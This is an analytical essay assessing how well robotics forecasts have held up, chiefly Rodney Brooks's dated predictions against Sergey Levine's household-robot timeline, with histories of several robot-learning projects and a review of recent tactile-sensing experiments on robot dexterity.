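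In mid-2026 Waymo was still well ahead of everyone else in the US, despite setbacks. It withdrew its cars from freeways in May after several safety incidents, and on 4 July they were involved in traffic jams lasting hours as people headed for the fireworks near the Golden Gate Bridge. Amazon's Zoox had expanded in San Francisco during the year, but Brooks wrote that it covered a much smaller area than Waymo and was still not really available to the public. General Motors closed Cruise, the third serious competitor, in December 2024 after nearly a decade and $10bn of development.

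Levine thinks household robots will have an easier start than cars did, because a robot can usually correct its own mistakes. Even if he's correct, people might argue about household robots as they have about the taxis. A robot that cleaned the kitchen and asked a remote operator for help twice an evening would satisfy many families. Brooks would call it hemming and hawing, and it wouldn't meet Levine's forecast either, which was for a robot that works unaided.

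### How much a correct NET forecast proves

A "no earlier than" (NET) forecast is wrong only if the event happens before the date given. Brooks's forecast of "no earlier than 2028" for a robot that can help elderly people out of bed will be correct whether one goes on sale in 2029, in 2060 or never. He also gives no probabilities, which makes it hard to tell his bold forecasts from his safe ones.

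You can see the effect with a Brier score, a standard way to grade forecasts that do come with probabilities. The score is the square of the difference between the forecaster's probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose Brooks had given some robot a 10% chance of arriving before his date, while an undecided rival said 50%.

| | Robot doesn't arrive before the date | Robot arrives before the date |
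|---|---|---|
| Forecast of 10% | 0.1² = 0.01 | 0.9² = 0.81 |
| Forecast of 50% | 0.5² = 0.25 | 0.5² = 0.25 |

The sceptic does better by 0.24 each time nothing happens and worse by 0.56 each time something does, so over a long list he comes out ahead if fewer than three in ten of the events come early. This isn't a demanding standard for difficult new technologies. Someone who had written NET 2060 next to all four robot predictions would have the same record on them today as Brooks.

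A correct NET forecast is more informative when other people expected the event sooner, as they did with driverless cars. Brooks keeps a list of forecasts about autonomous vehicles that he copied from a website in 2017, most of them by industry executives. In the January 2026 version, eighteen of the twenty forecasts were due by the end of 2025, and none had come true. Brooks was clearly a better forecaster of driverless cars than those executives.

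A comparable test of forecasts about household robots is coming up. Levine's median for a robot that can run a home is 2030. Brooks says that even an expensive robot that can merely find its way around almost any home will come no earlier than 2030. If Levine's robot arrived in the summer of 2030, it would fit both forecasts. But Levine's median implies a somewhat less than even chance that it arrives before 2030 begins, which Brooks presumably thinks very unlikely. These probabilities are close to the 50% and 10% in the example, so anyone can roughly score the two forecasts on 1 January 2030. The two men disagree more openly about robot hands, which Brooks expects to stay far below human ability beyond 2036.

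#### Predictions that nobody tested

Some of Brooks's correct forecasts are about things that nobody tried to build. He had predicted special freeway lanes for driverless cars no earlier than 2021, and garages where cars park themselves no earlier than 2023. He thought both were well within reach of existing technology, but work on them stopped when the industry set out to build cars that could drive anywhere without special roads. In January 2022 Brooks asked, "do I really deserve credit for predicting they wouldn't happen for a while?" He changed the colour of the freeway-lane prediction to mark himself as too optimistic.

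Brooks wrote in July 2026 that he had expected governments and other funders to see the shortage of carers coming and pay for basic research on robots for the elderly, but they hadn't. If he is right, the lack of such robots is evidence about research budgets as well as about how hard the problem is.

#### His record when lateness does count

BY dates are a harder test because Brooks can get them wrong by expecting too much. Seven fall in 2026 or earlier, all about spaceflight or press and academic opinion. Two were late. He expected two American companies to have launched people into orbit by 2022, but the second, Boeing, did not do so until June 2024. He also expected tourist flights to the edge of space to be running more than once a week by 2026, but both companies in the business have paused their flights. Outside the BY list, he expected a conversational agent with a long memory to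 be in use by 2025, which he now says was too optimistic.

It is doubtful that a third BY prediction came true. Brooks predicted that by 2020 the popular press would run stories that the era of deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers) was over. In January 2021 he counted this as fulfilled, chiefly because of an Economist article with a headline about an understanding of AI's limitations "starting to sink in". But describing a technology's limitations is different from declaring its era over. Brooks had told a commenter in 2018 that he meant only that the hype would burst. Even that is hard to reconcile with the much bigger wave of excitement about the same technology that ChatGPT started less than two years after he counted the prediction as fulfilled.

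His prediction of a "next big thing" beyond deep learning has a similar problem. He put it between 2023 and 2027. In January 2022 he wrote that the candidates, including transformer networks, all seemed to derive from deep learning, and that if nothing else turned up he would "probably have to give myself a bad grade". Nothing else turned up, but he later marked the prediction correct, deciding that large language models, which run on transformers, had met it in 2023.

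Brooks readily admits to only one early miss, which was about investors. He predicted that venture capitalists wouldn't realise before 2021 that a start-up needed more than "X + Deep Learning". In January 2021 he conceded that many had already realised this, and said he had made the prediction out of frustration with them.

In the same scorecard, Brooks compared GPT-3, an ancestor of the model behind ChatGPT, to a ouija board and said that the nonsense it produced would keep it out of any serious product. This prediction wasn't in the tables, so it doesn't affect his score, but it may matter more for robots than most of those that were. GPT-3 had learned from a huge number of recorded examples, and Brooks underestimated what more of the same would do. Levine and his colleagues are betting on the same approach for robots. Brooks could still be right about robot hands, because the force of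 a grip is much harder to record than text, but he has already been wrong on one big question about what data can't do.

#### What outsiders have made of it

Outside assessments of the scorecards are mostly favourable but fairly superficial. Slashdot's *Rodney Brooks Reviews 5-Year-Old Predictions, Makes New Ones on Crypto, Metaverse, Robots* (2023) relayed a Los Angeles Times column saying that most of his predictions had been "spot-on". The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) compared him with Elon Musk, who had wrongly predicted in 2015 that a fully autonomous Tesla would appear in 2018 and have regulators' approval by 2021. Brooks easily does better in that comparison, but it doesn't test his dates against those of other researchers.

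The sharper criticism comes from anonymous commenters in an online discussion of Brooks's post *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (2025). One thought he was congratulating himself over Waymo and that his standard was so vague that probably nothing the company did could meet it. This commenter had heard from friends that remote staff step in once every 100 miles or more, a figure no better sourced than the one Brooks uses. Another said anyone who wants a credible scorecard should put it on a forecasting site run by somebody else. That would deal with most of the problems above, because such sites fix the wording in advance and ask for a probability.

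### Where the dates come from

In the original 2018 post, Brooks explained that he starts by asking how much of a technology already exists. He called electric cars easy because they could reuse a century of work on brakes, wipers, seats and factories. Reusable rockets could draw on decades of liquid-fuelled rockets and on jets that landed vertically. For the hyperloop, a scheme for sending passenger capsules through tubes, nearly everything had to be invented, including a procedure for a capsule stuck a hundred miles from the nearest station. He rated it NIML ("not in my lifetime"), and the companies formed to build it have since shut down.

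From this he roughly ranks technologies by how soon they might arrive. If nobody has shown a technology in a laboratory, he considers it "a long, long way off", even when the physics allows it. If only prototypes exist, he considers it still a long way off. If people already use versions of it at scale and the remaining work is gradual improvement, he thinks it might come fairly soon.

He then allows for slow adoption. His favourite example is IPv6, the system meant to replace the internet's overcrowded addresses. Engineers had defined it by 1996, and there was no technical obstacle to using it, but by the end of 2017 it carried only between 2% and 20% of traffic, depending on the type. Brooks admitted that his rules of thumb would have predicted that everyone would be using it by about 2010. His method is therefore imprecise even on an example he chose himself, though in this case the error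 was that it was too optimistic.

Brooks has also experienced the delay himself. In *Deployment at scale takes decades*, he recalled a contribution he made 40 years earlier to a field that drones and farm robots now depend on. It took 30 years to start becoming practical.

In his August 2026 post on time scales, Brooks draws general rules from these observations. A research idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and some take far longer. Researchers published the first computational model of a neuron in 1943, but neural networks didn't take over image labelling until 2012. A rush of work often follows a solid demonstration, with a major improvement every six months or so, and Brooks thinks people watching this phase assume everything else will move at the same speed. Widespread use takes decades more, especially for machines, and he expects a technology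 to need over 50 years of use at scale before it reshapes the economy.

Brooks's main example for machines is the self-driving car. In 1987 he attended a talk about Ernst Dickmanns's van, which drove itself for 20 kilometres on a German motorway at up to 90 kilometres an hour. Nearly forty years later, driverless taxis operate in a few American cities.

Some dates in Brooks's 2018 table look early by his present rules. He allowed four years between a laboratory robot that can get around a home and an expensive product, and three years between a laboratory delivery robot and a deployed one. He now says that going from a demonstration to 99.9% reliability takes at least ten years. If the first solid demonstration of home navigation came in 2027, a product that reliable would arrive no earlier than 2037. This may be what he meant when he said that his product dates were in danger.

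A reader of the August post asked whether these cycles were getting shorter, perhaps taking ten years now instead of twenty to fifty. Brooks replied that everyone makes the "this time is different" mistake, and told the reader, "You are wrong." He gave no evidence about whether the cycles had shortened.

Brooks's own scorecard includes a machine that spread quickly, SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket. It had flown 46 times in the eight years before he made his predictions. By the end of 2025 it had flown 582 times, growth of 38% a year for eight years. Brooks calls this phenomenal and says he didn't see it coming. But it fits his 2018 reasoning, because the rocket was already flying regularly and further growth mainly required building and launching more of them.

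Brooks (2025), in *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale*, called this a golden age for putting robots to work, because other industries have made the components cheap. Smartphones lowered the price of cameras and motion sensors, and electric scooters did the same for strong motors and batteries. A three-dollar processor from a kitchen appliance can outperform the main computer of a robot built 15 years ago. By his rules, a wheeled robot that gets around on one floor could therefore spread fairly quickly. He sees no similar advantage for robot hands. In 2018 he wrote that those in wide use hadn't improved in 40 years, and the only improvement he has recorded since is in suction cups.

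## What both sides promised before 2025, and what came of it

Brooks began putting dates on his forecasts in 2018, and Levine gave Patel his in 2025. Both men had already been building robots for years, and they and their colleagues had often said in public what they hoped their robots would lead to. Most of the projects have since closed or changed hands, and their robots could do much less than those of 2026. What they said then is still worth checking, because most of us remember our old expectations as more sensible than they were.

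### From picking up staplers to wiping tables

In 2016 Levine worked at Google, where he wanted robots to learn to pick things up by practising. For *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning and Large-Scale Data* (2016), Levine, Pastor and colleagues ran between six and 14 robot arms for two months. Each arm had a two-fingered gripper, an over-the-shoulder camera and a metal bin of household and office objects. Together the arms made about 800,000 grasp attempts.

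At first the robots moved at random and succeeded 10% to 30% of the time. After each attempt, the robot checked whether its fingers had closed completely, then dropped whatever it was holding and compared pictures of the bin before and after. This showed whether the grasp had worked, so people didn't have to label the results and only had to switch the system on and change the objects.

The team used these attempts to train a network to predict, from a camera image, the chance that a possible movement would lead to a successful grasp. The robot compared dozens of possible movements, started on the most promising one, and chose again two to five times a second as the gripper moved. In the main test, it had to empty a bin of objects it had never practised on, such as staplers, tape dispensers and sticky notes. The table gives the share of grasps that failed.

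| | First 10 grasps | First 20 | First 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random movements | 67.5% | 70.0% | 72.5% |
| Hand-designed system | 32.5% | 35.0% | 50.8% |
| Learned, choosing from a single picture | 27.5% | 38.7% | 33.7% |
| Learned, correcting as it moved | 10.0% | 17.5% | 17.5% |

The two learned systems had the same training data, so the gap between them comes mainly from one system watching the gripper and correcting its path. The comparison with the hand-designed system is less fair because that system's depth camera was about a metre from the table and couldn't make out the small, flat objects left at the end. The paper acknowledges that many practical systems avoid this problem by putting a camera on the wrist.

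Training on more grasp attempts reduced failures. A network trained on the first eighth of the attempts failed on 47.5% of the first 30 grasps, compared with 25% for one trained on the first half.

Levine was cautious about what would follow. In *Deep Learning for Robots*, Levine (2016) wrote that machines had "a very long way to go" to match people even at grasping, and that this kind of work might "begin to bridge that gap". The paper warned that the network probably wouldn't cope with shelves or with a very different robot. In October, Levine, Lillicrap and Kalakrishnan (2016) wrote in *How Robots Can Acquire New Skills from Their Shared Experience* that learning from experience might let robots help elderly people with chores, but they gave no date. Google Research's follow-up in June 2018, *Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, called its new training method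 "a strong step towards more general robot learning algorithms" and also gave no date.

The 2016 paper also contains an early version of the deployment flywheel. Levine and his colleagues wrote that "in the long term" robots working in the real world could share their experience, which would be the best possible training data. Companies first reported this from robots with paying customers ten years later, in 2026, when Weave's laundry robot and Ultra's packing robot improved by learning from their own data.

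Meanwhile, Google's parent company, Alphabet, was trying to build a useful robot that learned. Hans Peter Brøndmo ran its Everyday Robot Project at X, Alphabet's laboratory for speculative ventures. He was more careful than most executives. In *Introducing the Everyday Robot Project* (2019), he wrote that robots were "much closer than ever" to becoming mainstream, but that the helpful robots he imagined were still years away.

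His robots had spent several months sorting rubbish in the company's offices. Tens of thousands of simulated robots practised every night, and the real robots then refined what the simulated ones had learned. When people sorted the rubbish, 20% of it was contaminated with things that belonged in another bin. The robots reduced this to less than 5%.

Brøndmo then set out to apply what a robot had learned in one task to another without rebuilding the robot or writing a lot of new code, which he said "could prove to be impossible". Two years later, in *Everyday Robots Are (Slowly) Leaving the Lab*, Brøndmo (2021) reported early signs of success. He described more than 100 prototypes that sorted rubbish, wiped café tables and opened doors. The team had reused its work on doors to teach the robots to push in chairs, though he gave no success rate for the chairs.

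He also compared the robots with the grasping work of 2016, when one robot would have needed four months to learn a simple grasp that succeeded 75% of the time. (Levine put the practice in his experiment at about 3,000 robot-hours, which is also about four months.) By 2021 a robot could learn to open a door with 90% success after less than a day of real-world practice. It also practised in simulation, but this was still a big improvement in five years.

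In early 2023 Alphabet closed Everyday Robots while cutting about 12,000 jobs. Wessling (2023), in *Alphabet closes Everyday Robots among layoffs*, wrote that the company had employed over 200 people and that its robots never seemed to reach the commercial stage. Some of the staff and technology moved to Google Research. A former employee said the company had never decided whether it was doing advanced research or making a product, but thought that with the right focus it could have had a meaningful product on the market in five years, or about 2028.

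Alphabet was cutting costs everywhere, so the closure is only weak evidence that the robots couldn't do the work. But its managers knew better than any outsider how the robots were doing, and they evidently didn't think a product was close enough to be worth waiting for.

### OpenAI's household robot and its Rubik's Cube

In June 2016, six months after its founding, OpenAI made a household robot one of its four technical goals (OpenAI, 2016). It planned to use learning algorithms to get another company's robot to do "basic housework". OpenAI wrote that such algorithms could "eventually" become reliable enough for a general-purpose robot. Ilya Sutskever, Greg Brockman, Sam Altman and Elon Musk signed the statement, so it came from executives as much as from researchers.

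Two months later, MIT Technology Review's *The Robot You Want Most Is Far from Reality* (2016) called this a "remarkably daunting" challenge. A cleaning robot would have to recognise different kinds of mess, plan a route through the rooms and deal with unexpected events.

OpenAI's best-known robot was a human-like hand that did no housework. From May 2017, the team worked on getting it to solve a Rubik's Cube. The hand's design was about 15 years old, and ordinary software worked out which faces to turn. A neural network had to learn how to turn them without dropping the cube.

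The network learned entirely in simulation, by reinforcement learning. No simulator could copy the friction and springiness of a real cube exactly, so the team varied the cube's size and weight, the friction of the fingers and much else. Whenever the network did well enough, the software widened the ranges. The team hoped that a network trained on so many simulated cubes would treat a real one as just another variation.

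In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019), OpenAI announced that its robot hand succeeded 60% of the time on scrambles that took 15 turns to undo, and 20% of the time on the hardest, which took 26. In the full paper, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) tested each network only ten times, so these figures mean six successes and two. The cube also contained sensors that measured how far each face had turned. When the network had to rely on camera images for this instead, it completed half of the hardest scramble in two of ten attempts and never finished it.

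The paper also shows how easily such a skill could be lost. The team took a network that had learned in 2018 to turn a block to a requested position, and ran it on the 2019 version of the hand. The median number of successful turns in a row dropped from 13 to 2, presumably because the team had changed the hardware and the simulation since then. A new network, trained for longer and on much more varied simulations, reached 42. The method had improved a lot, but a robot that needs retraining after every repair would be inconvenient in a home.

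OpenAI wrote that training a robot hand to do tasks as complex as solving a Rubik's Cube "lays the foundation for general-purpose robots". MIT Technology Review's *A robot hand taught itself to solve a Rubik's Cube* reported that the company saw the result as strong evidence for its approach. Others thought the company was overselling it. *Cube Controversy*, a commentary on the announcement, pointed out that after thousands of years of simulated practice the hand could only handle the puzzle.

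OpenAI didn't build on that work. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team*, the company decided in October 2020 to stop its robotics research. Wojciech Zaremba, who had led the team, first mentioned the decision publicly on a podcast in July 2021.

Zaremba gave his reasons in Gradient Dissent's *What could make AI conscious?*. He said OpenAI's methods worked extremely well where data was plentiful, but in robotics it wasn't. The team had originally thought it could "go very far with self-generated data and reinforcement learning". He was recalling this in 2021, but it fits what the team did with the cube. He had since come to believe that pretraining on general data such as text was an about a hundred times cheaper way to make a model smarter. He still believed in the robotics team's approach and said that a robotics company would probably have carried on, but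 OpenAI's aim was artificial general intelligence.

Zaremba also thought robotics next needed either a natural way to collect a lot of data or very powerful video models, though he expected the models to be so big that running them fast enough would be a problem. This was a good guess, since 1X has worked on video models and Physical Intelligence on collecting data. But he didn't say when any of it would happen.

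OpenAI dropped its household robot a little over four years after announcing it. Its robotic hand was a technical achievement, but it was unreliable and never led to a product.

### Pieter Abbeel goes into business

Abbeel, whose Berkeley group built the towel-folding robot, left OpenAI in 2017 to start a company with Peter Chen, Rocky Duan and Tianhao Zhang. They first called it Embodied Intelligence and later Covariant. The New York Times' *Researchers quit Musk for robotics start-up* describes a 2008 video that he liked to show. In it, an engineer remotely controls every movement of a robot as it sweeps the floor, dusts the cabinets, unloads the dishwasher, then opens a beer and hands it to a man on a couch. Abbeel's point was that the hardware could already do housework and only the software was missing.

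The company aimed at factories. Abbeel said in Electronic Specifier's *Berkeley startup to train robots like puppets* that his team could write the learning software once and then "simply provide new data" whenever a robot needed another skill. People would supply the data by controlling the robot through a virtual-reality headset. He told R&D World that a skill "might only need a day of demonstrations". According to MIT Technology Review's *These AI hotshots plan to reboot manufacturing by jumping inside robots* (2017), the effect on manufacturing could be huge if the start-up achieved even some of its aims.

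Abbeel's estimate of a day of demonstrations per skill is one of the few claims from this period with a number in it, and it looks a bit optimistic but not foolish. In 2026 an outside firm using Physical Intelligence's tools needed four days to get its robot smoothing the edges of parts, although that time presumably included more than recording demonstrations. A day of demonstrations doesn't make a robot reliable, and Abbeel didn't say how often one would succeed after that much training.

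Covariant found its customers in warehouses rather than homes. In 2024 Amazon hired Covariant founders Abbeel, Chen and Duan and about a quarter of the company's staff. It also paid for a non-exclusive licence to Covariant's models, including RFM-1, which let robots follow commands given as text or images. GeekWire's *Amazon hires Covariant founders, inks licensing deal with robotics AI startup* reported that Covariant would keep operating independently.

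*Amazon Boosted by Covariant* expected the deal to multiply the number of robots using Covariant's technology many times over, since Covariant had hundreds in use and Amazon more than 750,000. That estimate is too generous, because many of Amazon's robots only move shelves or pallets and have nothing to grasp with. Still, Covariant had a working product and paying customers, which neither OpenAI's team nor Everyday Robots ever had. Hundreds of robots after seven years is a modest result for a company that set out to change manufacturing. Abbeel's remark about the 2008 video remains unproven, since nobody yet sells software that could replace the engineer who made that robot unload a dishwasher eighteen years ago.

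### Brooks's own humanoids

Brooks was once as hopeful about humanoids as the people he now criticises. By his own account, he used a slide in 1998 to make much the same pitch that humanoid companies make today. Fernholz found that Brooks and his co-authors used the phrase "Holy Grail" for this sort of robot in a 1999 paper.

The robot he had in mind then was Cog, his learning humanoid of the early 1990s. He also wanted to use it to test ideas from cognitive science about how intelligence depends on the senses. Cog led to further research. Brooks writes in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that his group built seven different platforms, and that former members started an open-source humanoid project in Italy with a design that laboratories around the world have copied. But at the end of the 1990s humanoids were nowhere near ready to sell.

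Brooks succeeded with a much simpler machine, the Roomba, which did one job on wheels and had no hands. After building insect-like robots in the 1980s, he had predicted robots "everywhere in our world", without giving a date. So many homes have iRobot cleaners that he can reasonably say he was right, if vacuum cleaners count as robots. In the late 1990s he was fighting over pennies in the Roomba's manufacturing budget, and he seems to have had this in mind when his student Aaron Edsinger asked for advice about starting a company. Brooks told him to picture shipping a robot as a sheet of graph paper on which a whole dissertation fills one square. The other squares were reliability, manufacturing and deployment.

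He then tried humanoids again with Rethink Robotics, which he founded in 2008. The company made two factory robots, Baxter and Sawyer, which had a head, a torso and arms but no legs. Brooks designed them to work safely next to people. Researchers liked them, and Brooks says the company sold thousands to factories around the world.

The company closed in 2018 after failing to find a buyer, as VentureBeat noted. Industry observers told Fernholz that the mechanisms that made the robots safe also made them imprecise. Brooks blames the design for being too different from what robot buyers were used to. The two explanations are compatible, since buyers used to precise robots would notice the imprecision.

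Rethink's robots also used an old design for their hands. Brooks writes that their electric gripper had two parallel fingers like those he used at Stanford in the 1970s, and differed only in having a built-in camera. He ran a humanoid company for a decade without finding a better hand that was tough enough for a factory, which probably explains some of his pessimism about hands today.

Rethink was a technical success and a commercial failure, like several of the learning projects. It sold far more robots than Covariant had in use in 2024, but it isn't clear how many Brooks had hoped to sell, or by when, so "thousands" is hard to judge. Rethink's problems were with precision and customers, so its failure is weak evidence about whether a trained network can control a hand. Losing the company may have made Brooks a better judge of other people's robot companies, but it may also lead him to expect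 every new one to fail as his did.

### Why the two records are hard to compare

None of the learning researchers' statements above gave a date. Levine wrote "in the long term", OpenAI wrote "eventually", and Brøndmo wrote that it would take years. The former Everyday Robots employee mentioned five years, but was talking about what the company could have done if it had survived. Brooks's hopes for Cog and Rethink can't be scored either, though his 2018 tables can. There is no similar list from the learning researchers to compare with those tables.

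People who say robot-learning researchers have a bad forecasting record are mostly thinking of executives, who gave dates far more freely. The researchers don't have a good record either, because a forecast without a date can't be proved late. Levine's forecast became easier to judge only when he accepted five years as his median.

The laboratory results mostly held up, and researchers usually published their failure rates along with their successes. The household products they hoped for fared worse. OpenAI wanted to make a household robot but gave up. Everyday Robots hoped to help older people live independently one day, but its robots got only as far as Google's cafés. These few well-known cases can't give a reliable failure rate, but they suggest that a good demonstration by a strong, well-funded team is a poor reason to expect a product within five years.

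#### What almost nobody saw coming

The biggest change since then is the spread of pretrained models. Levine's robots of 2016 learned to grasp "from scratch", and the hand learned only from simulated cubes. Zaremba understood the value of pretraining by 2021, but his team had already spent years on other work.

The sceptics didn't foresee large language models either. In his January 2026 scorecard, Brooks asked himself whether he had seen them coming and answered "No and yes". He counts them as the "next big thing" he had predicted, but admitted that he'd had "no idea it would be LLMs". He explained that he forecasts how fast technologies develop and spread, not exactly what people will invent. This is a sensible way to forecast as long as new inventions don't change the speed, but his critics think pretraining has changed it for robots. His record up to 2018 can't show whether they're right,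 because hardly anyone had tried pretraining robots by then.

Some of the problems that MIT Technology Review listed in 2016 have become easier. A model trained on images and text can now recognise most kinds of household mess and suggest a reasonable order for cleaning them up, without being trained in that house. Handling unexpected events and judging how hard to grip a plate are still difficult.

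## Brooks's argument that today's humanoids will not become dexterous

Brooks first published his forecast about robot hands in March 2025, and six months later he gave his reasons in the essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. He was writing mainly about Tesla and Figure AI, which had both announced plans to train their humanoids on video of people at work. According to Brooks, Tesla's workers wore helmets and backpacks fitted with five cameras while they did jobs such as folding a T-shirt. He doesn't think any amount of this video will teach a robot to use its hands well. (He also argues that walking humanoids are dangerous when they fall, which is a separate problem.)

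His argument about hands has five steps:

1. End-to-end learning succeeded with speech, images and text because engineers had already found good ways to prepare each kind of data for it.
2. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch, store it and play it back.
3. Human dexterity depends on touch.
4. Video of people's hands is therefore the wrong data.
5. Training a robot to turn each sensation straight into a movement is also the wrong thing to learn.

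In his January 2026 scorecard, Brooks said he was confident, at least for the next ten years, that companies were collecting the wrong data and trying to learn the wrong thing. He also suggested that learning might not be the right approach at all, but said that this argument "may not hold up". So a robot that became dexterous by learning from better data wouldn't contradict his more confident claims.

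### How much help learning had with speech, images and text

Telephone engineers wanted to fit more calls onto each wire, so they worked out which parts of a voice a listener needs. Speech-recognition software builds on that work. Before its neural network starts learning, the software typically samples the sound 16,000 times a second, boosts the high frequencies that distinguish consonants, cuts the signal into overlapping 25-millisecond slices and splits each slice into frequency bands.

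Image recognition had similar help from the convolutional network, which checks every part of a picture for the same small patterns, so it doesn't have to learn separately what a cat looks like in each corner. Kunihiko Fukushima designed an early version in the 1970s, based on studies of the visual cells of cats and monkeys. For text, software first splits the words into fragments called tokens, of which there are about 50,000 for English. The network then turns each token into a list of numbers, 12,288 of them in GPT-3.

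Text is the weakest of Brooks's examples. By his own account, software chooses the tokens by counting which fragments are common, and the numbers that represent them are learned in training. People designed the scheme, but they put very little knowledge of language into it. Image recognition has moved in the same direction since 2020. Many systems now cut a picture into small squares and learn nearly everything else, and with enough data they do at least as well as convolutional networks. A learning system needs some workable way to take in its data, but building one may not require decades of engineering.

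The Toyota Research Institute has already produced a crude example for touch. In *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras*, Yang, Tangri and colleagues (2026) used a robot with a pressure pad on each of its two fingers. They treated the readings as pictures and gave them to the network that handled the camera images. That network had learned to see from ordinary photographs and was not designed for touch, but the readings still helped the robot a great deal on some tasks.

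### Whether anyone can record touch

Brooks thinks we don't know which parts of touch a recording must keep, because nobody can play a recorded grasp back to a person and ask whether it feels right. Recordings of sound and pictures were easier to test. For example, if a listener on a telephone line could follow the conversation, the signal still contained what mattered.

But laboratories now record and store touch. For *T-Rex*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 100 hours of touch readings, synchronised with camera images, while people teleoperated a two-handed robot with more than 200 everyday objects. Researchers can train a robot on the recordings and count how often it succeeds, without having to play a grasp back to it as they would to a person. This test is slower than a phone call, but it is usable.

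Some touch sensors also detect very fine detail. In GelSight robot fingers, a camera films the soft skin from the inside and software calculates how the skin has deformed. A vision researcher who works on GelSight says in MIT's *Q&A* on warehouse robots that these fingers can feel far finer detail than human fingers can.

A hand senses more than fine detail at the fingertips. Brooks cites an estimate of about 17,000 touch receptors in the hand's hairless skin, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. These receptors come in four types, some of which adapt quickly to pressure and some slowly. Biologists have found fifteen families of nerve cells involved in touch, and muscles and tendons have their own sensors for stretch and force. Each of Toyota's pads measures only pressure, at 512 points.

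Niu and colleagues admit that hardware still limits their robot. Its sensors distort, their calibration varies between devices, and the palm has no dense sensing. There is also no standard touch sensor. *TacO* (2026), which compares several kinds on the same three tasks, notes that researchers have had little evidence to help them choose one. Brooks is wrong if he means that nobody can capture touch, but he is right that touch has no sensor as well established as the microphone or the camera.

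### How much people depend on it

Brooks's evidence includes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips. She fails several times to get a match out of the box, can't pick up one that has fallen on the table, and fumbles to turn a match round once she is holding it. She eventually lights it, but takes four times as long.

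The evidence here is one person making two attempts. A roboticist who signed as Oliver commented under the essay that the woman had relied on her fingertips all her life, yet needed only about 20 seconds to find a way to manage without them. He was sure that with practice she would do about as well with numb fingertips as with normal ones. A robot that has never had touch has no such habits to unlearn. Oliver's own group has built robot hands that handle objects for long periods without any sensors, because the hands' material gives way and adapts to the object. He still agreed with Brooks about humanoids and expected that dexterity would eventually need sensing.

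Another reader mentioned Kim Stenger, a law clerk who was born without a sense of touch. Brooks replied that she had made a remarkably independent life for herself, but that her dexterity was very different from other people's and fell short of what factory work or nursing requires. This is a fair response to companies that promise a robot for every manual job. It is less convincing about homes, because Stenger's independence suggests that a robot could do at least some housework without touch. But she has a human brain and a lifetime of practice, so her example doesn't show that today's robots could learn to do the same.

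Brooks also contradicts himself about speed. He told the reader who mentioned Stenger that humanoid companies are betting on human dexterity at human speed. When someone else suggested that a slow robot could still be useful by working day and night, Brooks said he wasn't arguing about speed, and that current approaches wouldn't learn the tasks at all. The match videos support only a claim about speed, because the woman did light the match.

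In a better example, Brooks describes how he often reaches into an inside pocket of his bag that he can't see into, feels for the object he wants among several others and pulls it out. A camera outside the bag would not help with this task.

### Robots with and without touch

Yang and colleagues tested their robot on an easier version of the same problem, taking a marker out of an opaque bag. They also had it push a plug into a socket and wipe a whiteboard. For each task they trained four versions of the robot on the same set of about 200 demonstrations. Every version had cameras on the scene, but only some had touch pads or an extra wrist camera. The table gives the number of successes in 60 attempts.

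| Task | Neither | Wrist camera | Touch | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker from an opaque bag | 13 | 30 | 49 | 43 |
| Plug into a socket | 9 | 20 | 28 | 30 |
| Wiping a whiteboard | 13 | 28 | 43 | 39 |

The wrist camera gave the robot a sense that people don't have, and this partly made up for the missing touch. Brooks told one reader that he did not object to unusual sensors, only to the idea that ordinary cameras would be enough. Touch still did better than the wrist camera on all three tasks, although on the plug the difference could be chance. Touch made no difference when the robot only had to put a rigid block in a box, where it succeeded 15 times out of 25 with or without touch. The team tested one robot and one kind of sensor, and trained each version once.

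*τ: Learning Touch-Augmented Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern. When the researchers removed the part of their model that handles touch, it completed whole tasks 29% of the time instead of 71%, but still picked up the objects every time. A video of a humanoid picking things up is therefore very weak evidence that it can complete whole tasks without touch.

Touch can be fed into a network by simple or more elaborate methods, which *ForeTac-VLA* (2026), *Learning to Feel the Future* (2025) and Niu and colleagues compare. *TacPAC* (2026) describes a robot that predicts what it is about to feel and corrects its movement if it feels something else. In *ContactBench 1.0*, Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested two existing vision-only methods against the same methods with touch added. The table gives average success rates.

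| Test | No touch | Simpler touch input | More elaborate touch input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Niu and colleagues, six tasks, 16 attempts each | 42% | 58% | 65% |
| *ForeTac-VLA*, four tasks, 20 attempts each | 59% | 69% | 80% |
| *Learning to Feel the Future*, four tasks | 35% | 47% | 84% |
| *TacPAC*, five tasks, 20 attempts each | 22% | – | 64% |
| Xiang and colleagues, π0.5, four tasks, 30 attempts each | 56% | – | 42% |
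| Xiang and colleagues, Diffusion Policy, four tasks, 30 attempts each | 33% | – | 28% |

The first four rows seem to strongly favour touch, but in each of them researchers were testing a system they had designed to use it. The 84% also comes from a different system than the 35% and 47%, so we can't attribute the whole increase to touch.

Xiang and colleagues had less reason to favour touch, because they were introducing a set of tests rather than a robot. Using only a camera, Physical Intelligence's π0.5 tightened a screw with an Allen key in 17 of 30 attempts, while a version with touch succeeded in three. The two versions threaded a nut equally often, but the one with touch pressed with more than 40 newtons, roughly the weight of a four-kilogram bag, in 83% of attempts, against 27% for the other. Touch did help when the researchers changed something that is hard to see, such as how much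 force a task needs. They suspect that their sensors covered too little of the gripper and that the networks did not convert touch readings into suitable movements well.

Niu and colleagues had the same trouble when they simply added force readings to π0.5. Its average over twelve tasks fell from 17% to 6%.

I think these results support Brooks on preparation, since the same sense can help or confuse a robot depending on how engineers feed in its data. They don't support his pessimism about how long good methods will take to find, because all of these experiments came out within fifteen months of his essay and several of the gains are large. The robots are still far from reliable, though. Most learned each task separately, often from about 100 demonstrations, and failed at least a fifth of the time.

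### What a robot can learn from video

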